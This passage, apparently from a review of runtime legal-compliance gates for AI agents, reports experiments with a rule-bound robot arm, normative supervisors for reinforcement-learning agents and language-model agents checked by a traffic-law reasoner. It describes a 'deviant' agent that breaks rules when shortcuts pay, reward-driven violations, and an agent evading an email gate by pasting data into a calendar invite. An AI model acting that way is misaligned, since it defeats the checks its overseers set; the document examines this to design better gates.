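AgenticRei is fast because the engine does most of the reasoning when it loads the policies. For instance, it can infer in advance that a paediatric oncology record counts as protected health information, so it only has to look up the result when the agent makes a call. This works for rules and definitions that seldom change. Facts about the session, such as whether the agent has just read customer data, still have to reach the engine at call time. Joshi and colleagues describe the measurements as preliminary.

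### A robot arm under twelve rules

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, examined how an agent behaves when DDL constrains its plans. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, from one cell to the one directly opposite. The straight route always leads through the centre, which is normally off-limits. A coloured sign can change the rules during the run. These are the main ones, slightly simplified:

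```
R2:  cube                                  ⇒O ¬centre
R3:  red_sign                              ⇒O centre
R4:  green_sign                            ⇒P centre
R5:  yellow_sign                           ⇒O yellow_cell
R7:  yellow_cell, yellow_sign              ⇒C green_sign
R7b: yellow_cell, yellow_sign, was_centre  ⇒C red_sign
R9:  P(centre), P(¬centre)                 ⇒O ¬move
R10: cube                                  ⇒O ¬centre ⊗ exit_centre
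R11: white_sign                            ⇒O start_cell

R4 > R2     R4 > R10     R7b > R7
```

The other three rules keep the cube on the grid, send it to its goal and define what counts as being in a yellow cell. At the start of a run the sign turns yellow, and the cube has to go to a yellow cell. If it has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may cross; otherwise the sign turns red.

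The arm's planner receives a camera image and the arm's position, but not the cube's position. A learned model predicts what the scene will look like after each possible push. Small programs called probes then estimate the cube's position from that prediction, and the legal reasoner, which runs on the ASP implementation of DDL, uses the estimate as a fact. The planner compares plans of up to three pushes, carries out the first push of the best plan and starts again.

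Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that differ only in what they do with the legal result:

- The "realistic" agent ignores it and takes the plan that brings the cube closest to its goal.
- The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts will be illegal.
- The "deviant" agent treats each predicted violation as a cost equal to half the width of a cell. It breaks the law when the shortcut is worth more than that.

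Each agent ran 400 episodes, covering eight tasks in 50 variations each. An episode counted as lawful if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

The social agent stayed within the law in 64.7% of its episodes, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. But it reached its goal in 66.2% of episodes, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one. One reason for the lower success rate is that an early violation turns the sign red, and the social agent then has to stop.

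The social agent responded to the sign. When entry to the centre was forbidden, it moved the cube there on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when a green sign permitted entry.

Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. Legal reasoning would take as long as planning only if the planner called the reasoner about 750 times per push.

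### Wrong facts and false repair duties

To find out why the social agent broke the law so often, Waldner and colleagues gave a copy of it the cube's true position. The copy obeyed the law in 93% of episodes, 28 percentage points more than the original. Both used the same rules and planner, so the difference comes from perception. The researchers attribute the remaining violations to limits of the simulated environment.

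On average, the cube ended up 3.1 cm from where the model had predicted. The cells are 13.3 cm wide, so an error of this size often puts a corner of the cube across a cell boundary. In the worst 1% of cases, the error was at least 19 cm, which is more than the width of a cell.

Keeping an extra 4 cm away from forbidden cells as a safety margin helped the social agent a great deal. It obeyed the law in 88.7% of episodes and also reached its goal more often. A gate for office software could use the same idea by treating a record as health data unless a classifier identifies it as something else with high confidence.

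False facts also produced false duties. Under R10, a cube in the forbidden centre has to leave. The reasoner imposed this repair duty on the social agent 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre, so the agent had to make up for a breach it hadn't committed. The compliance rate doesn't record this. For the deviant agent, 57 of 141 repair duties were false.

In the licence, the equivalent would be an order to remove results the agent had lawfully published. A gate should therefore use a reliable source to confirm a breach before imposing a duty that is burdensome or hard to reverse.

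A software agent's actions are easier to identify than the arm's in one respect, because the typed fields in a tool call specify exactly which file the agent is trying to send. But the gate may need a classifier to determine whether the file contains personal data, and a classifier error has the same effect as misjudging a cube.

### The stop rule and the mid-run amendment

The rules are designed to conflict when the sign is red. R2 forbids entering the centre, R3 requires it, and neither rule has priority over the other. R9 makes the arm stop if it is permitted both to enter the centre and to stay out, so the choice is not left to the planner.

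This works only if R9 relies on permissions that come from the two conflicting duties, much as Governatori and Mullins propose. If a weak permission were enough, R9 would also apply under a green sign, when the cube may cross the centre but doesn't have to. The arm would then freeze when it is legally free to choose.

The social agent obeyed the stop rule in all 1,311 decisions where it applied. The deviant agent obeyed it in 215 out of 568, and the realistic agent never did. Stopping is harmless for an arm on a table, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records between two databases could leave both in an unlawful state. The rules also give the arm no way to call a human, so if it stops because of the conflict, it stays stopped for as long as the sign is red.

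In a separate experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule while the arm was working. At the third step the sign turned white, and R11 required the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 episodes the cube was in the centre at that moment. In 112 of these it had entered lawfully under a green sign, and the change of sign made its position illegal. Under the repair duty, the arm moved the cube out of the centre by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. The cube was back in its starting cell at the end of 329 of the 400 episodes.

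The reasoner can evidently handle an amendment at short notice. But a legislature would normally add a transitional rule for people who relied on the old permission, and anyone who updates an agent's rules during a task should do the same.

### Four readings of one ban

"The centre is off-limits" looks like a rule that leaves nothing to interpret. To turn it into a constraint on the arm, however, someone has to decide whether it covers the cube's middle point or its whole area, and whether it applies along the entire path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues took the recorded episodes and scored this one rule in all four ways:

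| Agent | Midpoint, whole path | Whole cube, whole path | Midpoint, at rest | Whole cube, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 13.8% | 11.3% | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Social | 94.8% | 65.5% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Deviant | 55.7% | 44.8% | 68.0% | 49.7% |

The social agent's compliance with the same ban, in the same episodes, is either 65.5% or 97.8%, depending on how the ban is read. (The 65.5% differs from the 64.7% above because it covers only this rule.) An agent that planned with a different reading would also have moved differently, and the table doesn't include that effect.

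Waldner and colleagues suggest that each rule should come with the measurement its drafters wrote it for, so that others can examine the engineer's choice. This is good advice for data law too. To encode a ban on transferring data abroad, an engineer must decide whether a transfer happens when a foreign server receives a file or when somebody abroad opens it. If the encoding doesn't record that decision, two companies can report very different compliance rates for identical conduct.

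### Supervisors for agents that learn

The robot study builds on earlier work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues placed a DDL reasoner between such an agent and its actions. Their agent plays a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which it must not eat ghosts. Before each move, the supervisor translates the game state and the norms into a DDL theory and derives which moves comply. The agent then chooses the compliant move it rates highest. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor selects the least bad one.

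A follow-up in 2022, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested the supervisor with a wider range of norms in the same game. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* moved the supervisor into training, where the agent receives a penalty whenever the reasoner derives a violation. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan also used norms to generate penalties in their 2024 work on "restraining bolts".

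| Approach | When the norms act | When a norm changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normative supervisor (2021, 2022) | Before each move | Edit the rule |
| Punishment from the supervisor (2022) and restraining bolts (2024) | During training | Train the agent again |
| Robot arm (2026) | While the planner compares possible pushes | Edit the rule |

An agent that has learned to avoid violations doesn't have to wait for a reasoner at runtime. But a training penalty for violations competes with the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent may learn to commit some violations when the reward outweighs the penalty. The deviant robot is a rough analogy, although its penalty applied to planning rather than training. It kept the centre clear in 44.8% of episodes, compared with 65.5% for the social agent, which ruled out predicted violations. A runtime filter is more practical for laws that change often. A company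 could still use penalties in training so that the filter has less to block.

A Pac-Man game also gives the supervisor exact facts, such as the position of each ghost, so perception errors like the robot arm's can't occur. Success in the game is therefore evidence about the reasoning and the choice of moves, but not about whether the system can get accurate facts.

### Language models with a traffic-law reasoner

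In *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke present a system in which language-model agents propose a driving action, find the relevant traffic rules and write queries to retrieve the facts. A Prolog program then decides whether the action is lawful. They worked with legal experts to encode 25 German rules, and tested the system on 60 artificial situations in which a vehicle blocks one lane of a two-lane road.

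Each answer received an F1 score, which combines the share of proposed actions that were right with the share of right actions that were proposed. With GPT-4o, the system scored 94.7%. Without the reasoner, GPT-4o scored 84.2% when it had the applicable rules in its prompt and worked through them step by step. The older GPT-3.5 scored about the same (84.9%) with the reasoner. These models are old, and a current one might make fewer mistakes with the rules in its prompt.

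The system did worse than plain prompting in one of the four types of situation, the one where overtaking was the right answer. Most of the errors there came from faulty queries, which again left the reasoner without correct facts.

As in Cedar and Rego, a missing fact can stop a ban from applying without any warning. If a query for oncoming traffic fails, the Prolog program concludes that there is none. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues gave both methods the applicable rules in advance, so the scores don't reflect mistakes in finding the right law.

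### Conditions that these tests leave out

None of these experiments runs a complete statute under the load of a working service. The largest set of rules is 200 copies of a short licence, and the largest piece of real law is one chapter of the GDPR, tested on randomly generated facts. AgenticRei's time of 10 milliseconds was measured on one machine. If a thousand agents send calls at once, some will have to wait, and the slowest response times matter more than the average. AgenticRei refuses a call when the engine times out, so a slow answer can itself cause a breach if the agent has to meet a legal deadline.

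The agents in these tests also had little opportunity to get around the law. A robot arm that can't cross the centre goes round it, which is the intended result. But a language-model agent that can't email a file might paste its contents into a calendar invitation, and a gate that checks only the email tool would miss this. Wang and colleagues scored proposed driving decisions, not what an agent does after several refusals.

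A fuller test could reasonably start with the Australian telecommunications code, which already has a LegalRuleML encoding. Researchers could give language-model agents real customer-service tasks under that code, record every call and refusal, and have lawyers judge a sample of the outcomes without seeing the gate's verdicts. The researchers would need to count wrongly blocked calls and false repair duties as well as violations, because a gate that refused everything would score well if they counted only violations.
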